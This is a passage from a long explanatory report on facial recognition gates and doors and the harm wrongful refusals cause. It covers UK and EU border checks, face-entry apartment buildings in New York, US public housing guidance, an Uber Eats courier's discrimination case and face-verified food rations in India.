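The UK opened its first passport-free gates at East Midlands Airport on 6 October 2026, Khaleej Times' *UAE-UK travel* (2026) reports. Border Force, the UK border agency, had tested the idea for three weeks at Manchester Airport a year earlier. Birmingham was to be next, followed by 11 more airports by early 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*.

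Only British citizens could use the new gates at first. The government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*, updated on 3 November, describes the service more broadly as available to "eGate eligible nationals" at participating airports.

Older UK gates use one-to-one matching, comparing the traveller with the photo in the passport chip. The new ones search a gallery of people due to arrive that day, which Border Force builds from airline passenger lists and passport photos. In UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports*, Border Force's director general, Phil Douglas, describes this as "a one in tens of thousands check" instead of one in 60 million. The gallery is still much bigger than one for a single flight, so the match threshold has to be higher for the same security.

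If the gallery search fails, the traveller puts their passport on the reader and the gate compares their face with the photo in the chip. If that fails too, they go to a Border Force officer. The passport check should help a traveller whose photo is missing from the gallery, perhaps because the airline's list misspelt their name, since it uses the chip's photo instead. It will help less if the camera photographs the traveller badly, because both attempts use the same camera and light.

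Tests by the Home Office, the ministry in charge of the border, found passport-free entry 25 percent faster than scanning a passport, according to LBC's *UK airports to allow passengers through e-gates without showing passport*. Some of the saving probably comes from avoiding passport problems, since travellers often place the passport badly on the reader and chips can fail. Staff still monitor the gates. But Border Force wants its officers to spend less time on routine immigration checks and more on crime, safeguarding and drugs, and Douglas intends "almost everybody" to use some kind of gate, according to Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*.

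As more people use gates, more of the remaining work will fall on the officers who deal with refusals. If 1,000 people arrive within half an hour and the gates refuse 2 percent of them, 20 people will need to see an officer. At three minutes each, one officer would take an hour to see them all, while two would keep up. The second officer would barely change the average traveller's wait but would noticeably shorten it for the last person in the refusals queue.

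That queue forms at what Border Force calls a "designated referrals desk". In a standard letter about the gates, the agency tells passengers that an officer has to check them there by hand, and apologises for any delay. It also refers people worried about a faulty passport to the Passport Office, which will examine it for free.

A failed face match is only one reason a UK gate may stay shut. The government's guidance also covers damaged chips, passports placed wrongly on the reader, missing digital travel permission, faults in the gates (which have at times failed nationwide), security enquiries and checks on adults travelling with children. According to the guidance, officers may not always be able to explain a refusal in detail, for reasons of national security. A traveller who never learns the reason can't tell whether to renew their passport, take off their glasses or correct an immigration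 record before the next trip.

In summer 2026, Border Force opened its gates to children as young as eight, provided they are at least 120 centimetres tall and an adult accompanies them. Faces change quickly at that age, so the gates will probably refuse children more often than adults. The official guide asks an adult travelling alone with children to go through first. If the gate then refuses a child, the child is separated from the adult until an officer steps in. Families with two adults avoid this because one adult goes first and the other goes last.

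### India and the Gulf

Digi Yatra, the Indian programme whose gates turned away the twins in Mumbai, requires passengers to do more of the preparation themselves. Before they travel, they register their face and identity in a phone app and share their boarding pass with the airport. Gates at the terminal entrance and further inside then check their faces. The programme is voluntary, and airports keep ordinary queues with manual checks, which is where the twins ended up. Most refused passengers lose the time they hoped to save. The delay is more serious if the ordinary queue is long, or if an airport cuts staff there because so many passengers have switched to the app.

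India's civil aviation security bureau plans to make face checks mandatory for airline and airport employees, Biometric Update reports. A worker whom the system often fails to match would face the problem on every shift, much like a tenant whose building uses facial recognition at the front door.

Dubai and Abu Dhabi have gone further by removing the stop at the gate. Registered travellers walk along a corridor while cameras identify them, and need not take out a passport. Britain modelled its passport-free gates partly on Dubai's system.

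A corridor is convenient when it works, but it makes refusals harder to manage. People photographed while walking are less likely to face the camera squarely. When the system fails to match someone in a moving group, staff have to pick out that person and stop them without holding up everybody else. A conventional gate does this automatically by keeping the refused person where they are. A corridor therefore needs staff close to its exit, even if they have nothing to do most of the time.

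### No official in sight

Gates in Indonesia kept refusing a traveller in a David Bowie T-shirt. A message on the screen said to consult an official, but nobody was there.

This fallback was nominally similar to the last step at a British gate, where a traveller who fails the automatic checks goes to an officer, but nobody staffed it. An officer could have quickly seen the cause or checked his passport.

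An inspection of only the equipment and its instructions would have found nothing wrong with these gates. An inspector also needs to fail a scan on purpose at a quiet hour and time how long someone takes to come.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

Most people who missed flights because of the new biometric checks at Europe's borders in 2026 had not been refused by them. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records a facial image and fingerprints from visitors from outside the EU when they enter or leave the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. Member states introduced the system gradually from 12 October 2025.

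Delays began before the Schengen Entry/Exit System was fully running. By December 2025, registration had lengthened border checks by up to 70 percent, with waits of up to three hours at busy times, according to *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025) by ACI EUROPE, which represents airports. In February, ACI EUROPE and the airlines warned of waits of four hours or more in *Airports and airlines call for immediate Schengen Entry/Exit System (EES) review*.

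The Entry/Exit System began full operation on 10 April 2026. *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026), a joint statement by ACI Europe and the airline association A4E, reports that one flight to the UK left without 51 passengers that day. Another had nobody on board when its gate was due to close, and 12 passengers had still not reached the gate 90 minutes later. Waits reached two to three hours even though border authorities made heavy use of partial suspension, which let them process travellers without taking biometrics.

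The European Commission replied that registering a traveller took only 70 seconds on average when the system was working at full capacity. Both sides could be right. If a flight brings 180 people who all need to register and four desks are open, the last person waits about 52 minutes at 70 seconds each. With only two desks open, the wait is an hour and three quarters, and it doubles to three and a half hours if a second such flight joins the queue.

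Nobody in this example has failed a face match. If 1 percent of the first 180 people failed, and each failure took two extra minutes to resolve, the wait at four desks would grow by less than a minute. Even a 10 percent failure rate would add only nine minutes. More accurate software would therefore have done little for the passengers who missed their flights in April, but opening two more desks could have helped them a lot.

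The industry's own list of main causes supports this, since it does not include face-matching errors. Rzeczpospolita's *Unijne przepisy powodują zapychanie lotnisk. Branża lotnicza proponuje zmiany*, a Polish news report from October, lists too few border staff, unstable computer systems, too few self-service kiosks and automated gates in use, and a pre-registration app with limited functions and availability.

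The EU's IT agency, eu-LISA, sued IBM, Atos and Leonardo in December 2025 over delays in delivering the Entry/Exit System (EES), according to *ЕС судится с тремя компаниями из-за проблем с системой въезда EES* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet Европейская правда on a story in The Guardian. Airports complain of faulty terminals and regular outages. The Commission maintains that the case concerns the development stage and is unrelated to how the system works now.

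CAPA's *ACI EUROPE, A4E and IATA call for 'immediate intervention'* reports that on 1 July airports and airlines wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking that member states be free to suspend the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) whenever passenger numbers exceeded what the border could handle. The EU turned down the request but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots", according to Corry's *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (2026).

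The rules became less clear in September. The formal grace period ended on the 6th, but *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (Corry, 2026) reports that nine member states got permission to delay full enforcement. By December, *94 ألف حالة رفض دخول إلى منطقة شنغن منذ أكتوبر 2025*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, said the option to suspend biometric checks had lapsed with no provision for extending it. Most likely, the general legal power expired and the Commission tolerated exceptions. This is awkward for a border commander with a four-hour queue, who needs to know in advance whether suspension is allowed.

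*Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that in October ACI Europe and A4E proposed six changes, including simpler handling of biometrics, more registration before travel, and a permanent power to suspend part of the process when waits become excessive. The two associations said that waits still routinely exceeded two hours and reached five in the most extreme cases. These figures come from organisations that want the rules relaxed, and the longest waits are a poor guide to a typical trip. In December, the Commission said that the system worked efficiently overall, with difficulties at some crossings.

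The heads of both industry associations accept that the EES has made Europe's external borders more secure. By early December the system had recorded more than 260 million entries and exits and identified over 2,000 people as threats to internal security, according to WAM's *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026).

The 94,000 "entry refusals" in that headline are cases in which the authorities did not admit someone to the Schengen area, not failures of facial recognition. The authorities can refuse entry for reasons such as a missing visa or an earlier overstay. These refusals amount to about one in 2,800 recorded crossings, or about one in 1,400 entries if half the crossings were entries. Neither figure measures how often the cameras failed to match a traveller, or how many of those travellers were entitled to enter.

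Face matching will probably matter more as the system matures. A visitor who has already registered should need only a quick comparison with the stored image on the next trip, so registration queues ought to shrink. The quality of that image will affect every later crossing, and staff took many images in crowded halls under pressure to keep the queue moving. Partial suspension gets people to their flights, but a first-time visitor whom officers let through without biometrics has no stored face to compare and will have to register on a later trip.

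## Entrances to public and rented housing

The photo taken at registration affects every later scan at an apartment door, as it does at a border. But tenants are scanned every time they come home, far more often than a visitor to Europe, who may be scanned twice a year. The landlord decides who registers, whether tenants keep their keys, and whether anyone answers the intercom at night.

### How a face-scanning entrance works

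Knickerbocker Village, a 12-building apartment complex in Lower Manhattan, began installing face-scanning doors in 2013. Residents enrolled by posing for five photos in front of the building's security cameras, according to The Real Deal's *Face time at Knickerbocker Village with new high-tech security* (2014). At the door, a camera photographs the person and the software searches the residents' photos. If it finds a match, it opens the door, shows a green light and greets the resident, in Cantonese if needed. The general manager, Vincent Callagy, said in Security Systems News' *Smile for entry* that the whole process takes about six seconds.

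At one Manhattan apartment complex, anyone the facial recognition software does not recognise can use an intercom that reaches the security desk and residents' phones. Visitors and couriers get in this way because their faces are not in the system. In Security Today's *Integrator Chooses FST21 SafeRise Solution to Secure Massive Manhattan Apartment Complex* (2013), Brian McLaughlin, whose company installed the doors, describes the intercom as basically a back-up to the facial recognition.

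One server can run several entrances, so the owner has to decide whose faces each door should accept. The first Knickerbocker building had about 400 people enrolled. At a threshold where one pair of strangers in 10,000 matches, a stranger at its door would have about a 4 percent chance of matching somebody. If the door searched all 4,000 residents of the complex, that chance would rise to about 33 percent. The owner would then need a higher threshold, so the door would reject more residents. Limiting each door to the people enrolled in its own building avoids this, but residents can then no longer let themselves into another building to see a friend.

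### What differs from an airport

Airport gates mostly operate while staff are at work, but a front door also has to let people in at four in the morning, when the desk may be unstaffed and the neighbours asleep.

Tenants also use the door so often that a small failure rate adds up. In the earlier example of a building with 100 tenants, the five whom the system recognised poorly each failed two tries in a row 19 times a year. An airport could treat each of those failures as an isolated bad scan, but a landlord who looked at the records would see the same five names and could enrol those tenants with a better photo or give them a key.

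Many people who need to enter a residential building do not live in it. A home-care agency may send one aide on weekdays and another on Saturdays to a resident who cannot reliably answer an intercom. The landlord can enrol the weekday aide, but must then collect facial data from someone who never signed a lease and remember to delete it later. The system will still not recognise the Saturday aide unless the landlord enrols that person too.

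Children are the other difficult group, because their faces change as they grow and stop matching their photos. A new photo every year would probably prevent most wrongful refusals, provided that someone takes it. A child refused entry after school may have no phone and may be too short or too shy to use the intercom.

A traveller refused by a gate can usually join the ordinary queue, but a tenant has no other home to go to, so the obvious option is to follow a neighbour in. Knickerbocker's system flags anyone who does this as "tailgating" and alerts the guards, whether the person is a resident or a trespasser. The alert may bring a guard who knows the resident.

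### Knickerbocker Village

Knickerbocker Village opened in 1934 and has about 1,600 apartments. Its residents are largely Asian American immigrants, many of them elderly. It is privately owned affordable housing, unlike public housing, which a government agency owns and runs.

Management asked McLaughlin for help with security after Hurricane Sandy hit the area in 2012, according to *Landlord Technologies of Gentrification* (McElroy, Vergerio and Garcia-Salazar), a report from the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, which opposes such systems. McLaughlin recommended SafeRise, made by the Israeli company FST21. Callagy wanted to know which of the 4,000 or more people who came and went each day were residents or invited guests and which should not be there. The software's tracking and "tenant control" features also appealed to him, according to Security Today.

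The pilot covered one building of about 140 apartments. Callagy reported that he had not heard one complaint, which had never happened in his 27 years as manager, and management went ahead with the other 11 entrances. About seven months in, with the system running in two buildings, he had still heard none. Under the old card system, he said, residents got irritated when they had to come to the office for a new card. Face entry has a real advantage here, because residents have no card to lose.

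The two trade articles are still weak evidence that the doors worked well for everyone. They quote only people who managed, sold or installed the system, and neither gives a refusal rate. A resident who waited ten minutes for a guard to answer might never have mentioned it to the general manager.

The tenants' association disagreed. Its co-chair, Christina Zang, asked why an affordable housing complex needed such an expensive system, and pointed to news reports that facial recognition is biased against women and people of colour. McElroy writes in *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (2023) that residents had pressed for the system's removal without success.

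The height of the cameras suggests who might have had trouble. McLaughlin mounted them about 75 inches above the floor, and said they would recognise both an exceptionally tall person and someone in a wheelchair. Shorter people would look up, which also puts more light on their faces. But a wheelchair user whose eyes are four feet from the floor, with the camera six feet away, would have to tip their head back about 21 degrees to face it squarely, and Grother's "capture envelope" allows an error of only 5 degrees. Most people can tip their head back that far, but some elderly residents with stiff necks cannot, and they would have the same difficulty every day.

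The software's age is another concern. FST21 supplied it in 2013, just before neural networks made facial recognition much more accurate. The company later renamed itself FST Biometrics, and in 2018 security industry websites reported that it was shutting down. McElroy and colleagues found no indication that its systems had gone out of service. If nobody has replaced the matching software since, residents are using a product that is more than a decade out of date and no longer supported by its maker.

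By the time the system was running in two buildings, many residents had thrown out their access cards, and the plan was that soon everyone would. Without a card, a resident whom the system refused had only the intercom and the guards. Callagy had four guards on duty for the whole complex, and he acknowledged that they could not watch its 128 cameras all the time. If 4,000 people each came home once a day and 1 percent of them needed help, the guards would get 40 calls a day. That would be easy to handle if the calls were spread over 24 hours, but if half came in the two hours after work, the guards would get one every six minutes, on top of the visitors and deliveries already coming through the intercom.

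### Atlantic Plaza Towers

Tenants in Brooklyn stopped a similar plan before it started. Atlantic Plaza Towers, also privately owned, is a pair of 24-storey buildings in Brownsville with 718 apartments. The towers were built in the late 1960s under a state affordable housing programme called Mitchell-Lama, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn Landlord Wants To Install Facial Recognition Tech At Rent-Stabilized Complex*. The apartments are rent-stabilised, which means the state limits rent increases and protects tenants' right to renew their leases. The owner therefore needed permission for the new doors from the state housing agency, New York State Homes and Community Renewal.

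The owner, Robert Nelson, applied in July 2018. He did not tell the tenants, who found out that autumn when the agency wrote to them, according to Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application* (2019). Hundreds sent letters of objection. In February 2019 Nelson's company sent a security representative to explain the system, made by StoneLock. Tenants said the representative could not answer basic questions about the system's accuracy or who would see their data.

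On 1 May 2019, more than 130 tenants filed a formal opposition. They argued that the owner had not identified any safety problem the system would solve in buildings that already had a guard, key fobs and cameras running day and night. When the housing agency approved key fobs in other buildings, it had ruled that the fob databases could not contain confidential details such as passport or social security numbers, and the tenants argued that a face template was at least as sensitive. State law also entitles rent-stabilised tenants to renew their leases on the same terms, and the tenants said that requiring a face scan to get in would change those terms.

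The tenants also feared being locked out. About 90 percent of them were people of colour and 80 percent were women, and according to the filing, the owner could not guarantee them uninterrupted access to their homes. Their demand was fair, but one figure they cited was misleading. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019) reports that tenants cited research by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, in which some systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 35 percent of the time. Those systems classified faces by gender, whereas a door system compares a face with stored photos. With good software, the gaps between groups in failed matches are far smaller. The tenants had no error rate for StoneLock itself, and since it never ran in their buildings, nobody knows how many of them it would have refused.

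The tenants had a better argument in the layout of the entrance. Fabian Rogers, a tenant who helped lead the campaign, described three doors in Brooklyn Eagle's *Fighting facial recognition tech, new bill would mandate keys* (2019). The first was open to the public, the second needed a fob, and the third, past the security desk, also needed a fob. Rogers said the face scanner would go on the first door. If so, a tenant it refused would have been left in the street, with two doors between them and the guard's desk. The guard could have helped only by noticing the tenant or answering some kind of intercom.

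Accounts differ on whether tenants would have kept their fobs. McElroy writes that the scanner was to replace them, and management promised in its flier an entrance where tenants would touch nothing and show only their faces. Rogers and his fellow organiser Tranae' Moran described the scan as an addition to the existing security. Replacing the fobs would have left tenants whose scans often failed without a fallback, while adding the scan to the existing security would have given them another check to pass.

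Relations between the tenants and management were already bad. CityLab (2019) reports that when some tenants met in the lobby to discuss the plan, management sent them a notice with security camera pictures of them and a warning not to loiter there. Nelson's company said that it wanted a safer environment for tenants, and that it would encrypt the data and never sell it.

In November 2019, Nelson came unexpectedly to a town hall that tenants had arranged with representatives of elected officials and announced that he was cancelling the plan, according to The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019). The tenants' success gave tenants elsewhere an example to follow. But because they won through public pressure, the state did not have to decide whether a face scan changes the terms of a lease, and no legal precedent was set.

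### Cameras that watch tenants

The same software can open a door or identify people in a hallway, but its mistakes cause different harms in each use. If the door refuses a tenant, someone needs to open it within minutes. If a landlord uses camera footage to accuse a tenant, the tenant needs to be able to see that footage and contest it, perhaps months later.

Some camera systems monitor housing without controlling who gets in. At the Diego Beekman Mutual Housing Association, which runs 38 affordable buildings in the Bronx, guards watch video from a 12-block area around the clock, using cameras capable of facial recognition. Residents and neighbours interviewed for the Bronx Times article *Facial recognition finds its match in once crime-plagued Bronx housing complex* said they don't mind. Their acceptance matters, but it concerns cameras that don't control access to anyone's apartment.

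GateGuard, an intercom sold as a "virtual doorman", photographs every visitor and offers optional facial recognition. McElroy and colleagues quote sales emails that urged New York landlords to use it to catch illegal subletting, evict the tenants and merge their apartments into a larger one at market rent. In 2018 the company's founder, Ari Teman, claimed that landlords had used it in evictions from more than 600 rent-stabilised apartments. He was selling the product and may have inflated the number. A 2019 state law has since made such evictions much less profitable.

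Wrongful refusals could make entry records less reliable as evidence that a tenant has moved out. Landlords sometimes try to prove this, and Veritas, a San Francisco landlord, used camera footage to do so in a case it lost. If an entrance records each successful face match, a tenant who usually fails the scan and follows a neighbour in would appear to come home far less often than they do. A landlord or judge would need to know about the failed scans to interpret the log correctly.

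### What public housing agencies told GAO

In the United States, roughly 3,300 local agencies run public housing for about 970,000 households. For its July 2025 report, GAO interviewed ten of these agencies, chosen to vary in size, region and use of facial recognition. GAO warns that the ten do not represent all 3,300 agencies.

All ten agencies said facial recognition can make housing safer. Those that used it did so mainly to control who entered, and officials said it helped keep out people who might commit crimes inside. This is plausible, particularly where outsiders regularly get in with borrowed or copied keys. But GAO reports the agencies' opinions and gives no figures for crime before and after installation, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

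Advocacy groups told GAO that facial recognition makes more errors with some demographic groups, particularly Black women. GAO warns that in housing such errors "could result in frequent access denials for some individuals", but it did not count refusals at any building. The companies it interviewed blamed errors on poor lighting, facial expressions, covered faces and old or low-resolution photos. Landlords can do something about nearly all of these.

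The agencies wanted more help from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which funds and oversees them. Six of the ten asked which uses of facial recognition HUD permits. Six asked about consent, including whether a sign in the lobby is enough, whether consent must be in writing, and what to do if a tenant says no. Five asked about handling data, such as how long to keep a photo after a tenant moves out, and only one asked about accuracy.

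The topics GAO lists do not include what to do when the system fails to recognize a tenant at the door, and GAO does not describe any agency's procedure for this. Agencies may have procedures, or may consider the answer too obvious to need guidance. The question about tenants who decline facial recognition is related, because an agency that lets them decline has to give them another way in, which a tenant whose scan fails could also use.

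In September 2023, HUD wrote to the agencies, advising them to balance security against residents' privacy when they use surveillance technology. The letter gives no specific direction on running a facial recognition system. GAO recommended more detailed guidance, but HUD officials said they had no plans to add to the letter. They wanted to preserve the agencies' autonomy, and said new guidance would first require a survey of all 3,300 agencies, which would strain HUD's resources. GAO replied that the risks were well documented and that HUD could write guidance without a survey. GAO's argument was stronger, since six agencies had already explained what they didn't understand about consent.

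HUD later changed its position, telling GAO in December 2025 that it would issue written guidance on permitted uses, consent, data and accuracy, and hire a specialist to help draft it. It gave no date, and GAO still listed its own recommendation as open in April 2026. Guidance for public housing agencies would not bind the private owners of Knickerbocker Village or Atlantic Plaza Towers.

### A ban, or consent and a key

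Owners and agencies defend face entry mainly as a safety measure, and some tenants agree. Miriam Moussiliou, the mother of an eight-year-old at Atlantic Plaza Towers, told CBS News in *Residents At Brooklyn High Rise Fighting Plan* that she liked the plan because "we have to know who comes in, who comes out". Knickerbocker's manager also cites convenience, which has some value for someone with arthritis or an armful of shopping.

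The leading tenant campaigners want the technology out of homes. Moran and Rogers, the Atlantic Plaza organisers, called for a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric systems in residential buildings, to give lawmakers time to write rules for a technology they consider immature. McElroy, a scholar who works with them, objects to the errors but also argues that landlords use such systems to watch poorer tenants, catch them in small breaches of the lease and replace them with richer ones. More accurate software would not answer that second objection, and might strengthen it, because it would also be better at tracking people.

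A third position would allow face entry for tenants who choose it, provided that everyone also has a key, fob or card. This would solve most of the problem of wrongful refusals, because a tenant the camera fails to recognise, or a child who has outgrown the photo, could use that instead. It also meets the objection of Samar Katnani, the Atlantic Plaza tenants' lawyer, that nobody should have to surrender biometric data to enter their own home.

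Letting tenants keep keys weakens the owner's case for installing the system. Atlantic Plaza's management told tenants that face entry would keep keys away from "the wrong people". If every tenant still has a key, anyone who borrows or steals one can get in, and the scanner adds convenience but little security. An owner who cares mostly about security therefore has a reason to take the keys away, but a tenant without a key may be locked out when the scanner wrongly refuses them. Fobs partly solve this problem because the owner can cancel a lost one, but this does not stop a tenant from lending one to a friend.

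Consent also means less in housing than in most places, because a tenant who refuses the landlord's camera still has to deal with that landlord over repairs and the next lease. An airline passenger can ask for a passport check instead and never see the gate agent again. Supporters of a ban are right that some tenants will agree out of fear, but a ban would also take the choice away from tenants like Moussiliou. Whether that is justified depends mainly on how well the law can stop landlords from misusing the data, since a spare key can deal with the lockouts.

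### Bills and laws

Members of Congress introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act in 2019. It would have prohibited facial recognition in most housing that receives HUD funding and required HUD to report on how landlords had used it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors have since reintroduced it. Such a ban would cover public housing but not private buildings without federal subsidies.

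New York City regulates these systems through its Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021, which covers apartment buildings with electronic entry, whether by fob, phone or face. Landlords need a tenant's express consent before enrolling them, generally have to delete entry records within 90 days, and may not use the data to harass or evict anyone. The eviction rule is aimed at the sort of use that GateGuard recommended in its sales emails. The deletion rule protects privacy but also removes the landlord's record of refusals, so a tenant who is repeatedly refused entry should write down the dates and times.

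In 2019, during the Atlantic Plaza dispute, New York City Council members held a hearing on a bill to require landlords to provide keys. In 2024 the council's *Int. No. 425* proposed to amend the 2021 law's rules on biometrics, with a definition that covers the way people walk as well as their faces. An opinion article in City Limits supported a council bill to ban the collection of biometric data in residential buildings.

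New York State Senate bill *S. 10635* is the most practical proposal for someone who is locked out. It would entitle every lawful tenant and occupant to a free key, fob, card or digital key, including children if a parent or guardian asks for one. Electronic entry to an apartment could not depend on a web-based app alone, and a tenant with a religious objection to electronic entry could ask for a non-electronic way in. Because the bill gives people another way in when the camera fails, it does not need to define an acceptable error rate for cameras, which would be hard to enforce. A visiting carer would still need the resident to lend them a key or let them in.

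### Viewing an empty apartment

Some landlords use a face check to let prospective tenants view apartments on their own when no letting agent is free. The prospective tenant typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. If they match, the system issues a code that opens the apartment for about an hour. This is one-to-one matching, as at the Charlotte airport gates.

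A refused viewer may lose the apartment to someone who saw it first, though they still have a home to go back to. The check usually happens on a phone, often before the person sets out, so there is time to fix a failure if the company has staff who can compare the two pictures and send the code themselves. A landlord could also offer a viewing with an agent, but for a popular apartment this only helps if the agent can come the same day.

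## What a wrongful refusal costs the person

The loss from a wrongful refusal depends on what the person was trying to access, how long it takes them to get through, how often the system refuses them, and whether other people treat the refusal as a sign of fraud. Someone wrongly refused entry to an apartment viewing can go and see another apartment, but a courier wrongly locked out of a work app may lose a week's income.

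### Thirty seconds, a night or a week

Systems with the same error rate can delay the people they wrongly refuse for very different lengths of time. Suppose three systems each wrongly refuse 1 percent of attempts by people entitled to access, or 100 in every 10,000. At a border gate, an officer checks the refused traveller's passport in 30 seconds. At an apartment entrance late at night, nobody answers the intercom, and the tenant waits eight hours for the morning staff. A delivery app suspends the refused courier for a 40-hour working week.

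| What the refusal costs | Time lost by 100 people | Refusal rate that would cost only 50 minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-second passport check | 50 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| A night outside the building | 800 hours | 1 in 96,000 |
| A week without work | 4,000 hours | 1 in 480,000 |

No software is likely to reach the last of those rates. VisionLabs-10, one of the better algorithms in NIST's boarding simulation, failed to recognise about one traveller in 5,000 even with several stored photos of each. Quick human help would achieve far more. If someone at the delivery company restored each account within ten minutes, the 100 couriers would lose a total of 17 hours instead of 4,000.

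Hours lost are a crude measure of the harm. A night outside in January can be dangerous, and someone who loses a week's pay may be unable to pay the rent. Deadlines matter too, since a traveller delayed by 20 minutes will miss a flight that leaves in 15.

The table also does not show whether the same people are refused repeatedly. If 100 couriers were each suspended once, each would lose a week's pay. If five couriers were each suspended 20 times, each would lose 20 weeks' pay, and would probably have to find other work long before that.

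Suspicion can make a refusal last longer. Someone whose face does not match looks more like an impostor than someone who has forgotten a key, so staff may investigate instead of helping.

The best-documented serious losses come from face checks on phones rather than at gates. As at a gate, the software compares a live face with a stored one, and old photos and bad light cause failures. Phone users may even have an advantage, since they can often move somewhere brighter and try again. But somebody has to deal with a traveller who is stuck at a gate and holding up a queue, while a suspended account delays only its owner, so there is less pressure to fix it.

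### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, England, in November 2019. Couriers must pass a face check to get work through the app. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the check as a safety feature that Uber introduced to meet its UK licensing requirements.

Manjang, an Uber Eats courier, had continual trouble with the facial recognition check. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator. The EHRC and his union helped pay for his legal case. The EHRC objected that Uber Eats had neither told him that his account was being deactivated nor given him an effective way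 to challenge the decision. The company later let him back on, but never fully explained why.

He went to an employment tribunal in October 2021. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, lists his claims as indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The union argued that the number of selfies the app had required amounted to racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

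Uber asked the tribunal to throw out the case. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed its decision in September 2023. It had scheduled a 17-day final hearing for November 2024, but the two sides settled in March of that year for an undisclosed sum. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), a law firm's bulletin, points out that the settlement left the claim of racial bias in the software untested. The settlement is therefore weak evidence for or against such bias.

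Uber replied that its ID check "includes robust human review", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. If the photos really were of Manjang, the review failed to protect him, whether nobody looked at them before the company removed him or a reviewer looked and agreed with the software. Manjang said he could not have challenged such a large company without the regulator, the union and his lawyers. Few couriers have that support for a case lasting two and a half years.

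### Food rations in India

India gives take-home food rations to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children through about 1.4 million local centres called Anganwadis. Face matching became compulsory for these rations on 1 July 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*. Counterview (2025) reports that officials had told workers the day before to reinstall the government's app, which no longer let them skip the face check.

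The ministry in charge wants only the registered person to get the food. A woman enrols once, verifying her identity against Aadhaar, the national ID system, with a code sent to her linked phone and a picture of her face. The app then matches her face each month when she collects the ration, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. Parents or guardians do the scan for young children.

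Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 Anganwadi workers in three states, and some of the women they serve, for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. One of these women, called Preeti in the article, was nine months pregnant and anaemic in November 2025 and had received no rations for four months. The app could not match her face to an Aadhaar photo taken before her marriage. She twice travelled four kilometres to a government office to update the photo, and both times staff told her the server was down. In December she had a healthy baby, but her name was still missing from the system.

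Another woman, Renu, was 26, and her photo was from when she was 18. The code she needed went to her husband's phone, which he had with him on a building site in Delhi. After she lost her place on the list, her four-year-old son was at risk of losing his pre-school place and meals too, because his records depended on hers.

In both cases the worker holding the phone knew the woman in front of them and could tell that the refusal was wrong, but had no authority to override it. When superiors told one of these workers, Shyamla Devi, to remove four children from the list, she stretched the food she had and fed them anyway. Women elsewhere accused the workers of keeping their rations.

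The government has since added some fallbacks. An update in February 2026 let workers register pregnant and nursing women with other documents, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approved. The ministry also lists offline face matching, a helpline, and an option for women to nominate somebody else to collect the food, according to The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). These should help with lost phones and bad connections, but they help less if nobody knows about them, and Preeti had never heard of the helpline.

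The ministry reported that 97.87 percent of 43.7 million eligible people had completed verification and face matching by June 2026, leaving 932,322 who had not. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of failed checks, but the ministry did not give a number.

The match rate is also hard to interpret because it can rise when people are removed from the list. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors, under pressure to show full completion, instructed them to remove women who kept failing and add others who could pass. If five women in 100 fail, the match rate is 95 percent. If four of those five are then removed, the rate rises to 95 out of 96, or 99 percent, even though no more women have received food.

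Some of the criticism also goes beyond the evidence. Rizwan writes that nearly half of those eligible "had been locked out" by the end of 2025, because only 52.7 percent had received rations through facial recognition. But that figure does not separate people whose scans failed from people whose centres had no food, and some centres in Jharkhand had none to hand out for two months. The official figures also differ. Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take Home Ration scheme* gives 27.9 million recipients out of 47.3 million, or 59 percent.

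A different ration scheme, in Jammu and Kashmir, has a much better fallback, at least on paper. An order in October 2026 called face checks mandatory at every ration shop from November, according to ETV Bharat's *Jammu Kashmir Ration Dealers Oppose Govt's Move to Introduce Face Authentication* (2026). Shopkeepers asked how a family would eat if its registered head was ill or away. The official in charge then said the face check was optional. People could still use a fingerprint, an iris scan or a code sent to their phone, and any adult in the family could collect the food.

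In *Facial authentication to speed up ration distribution, curb 20% misappropriation*, Verma reports the official's estimate that a face scan takes about ten seconds, while repeated fingerprint attempts can take nearly two minutes. Manual work wears down fingerprints, so for many labourers the camera is the fallback. If the shops really offer all four methods, facial recognition should reduce the number of people who go home without food.

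### A day's work that nobody records

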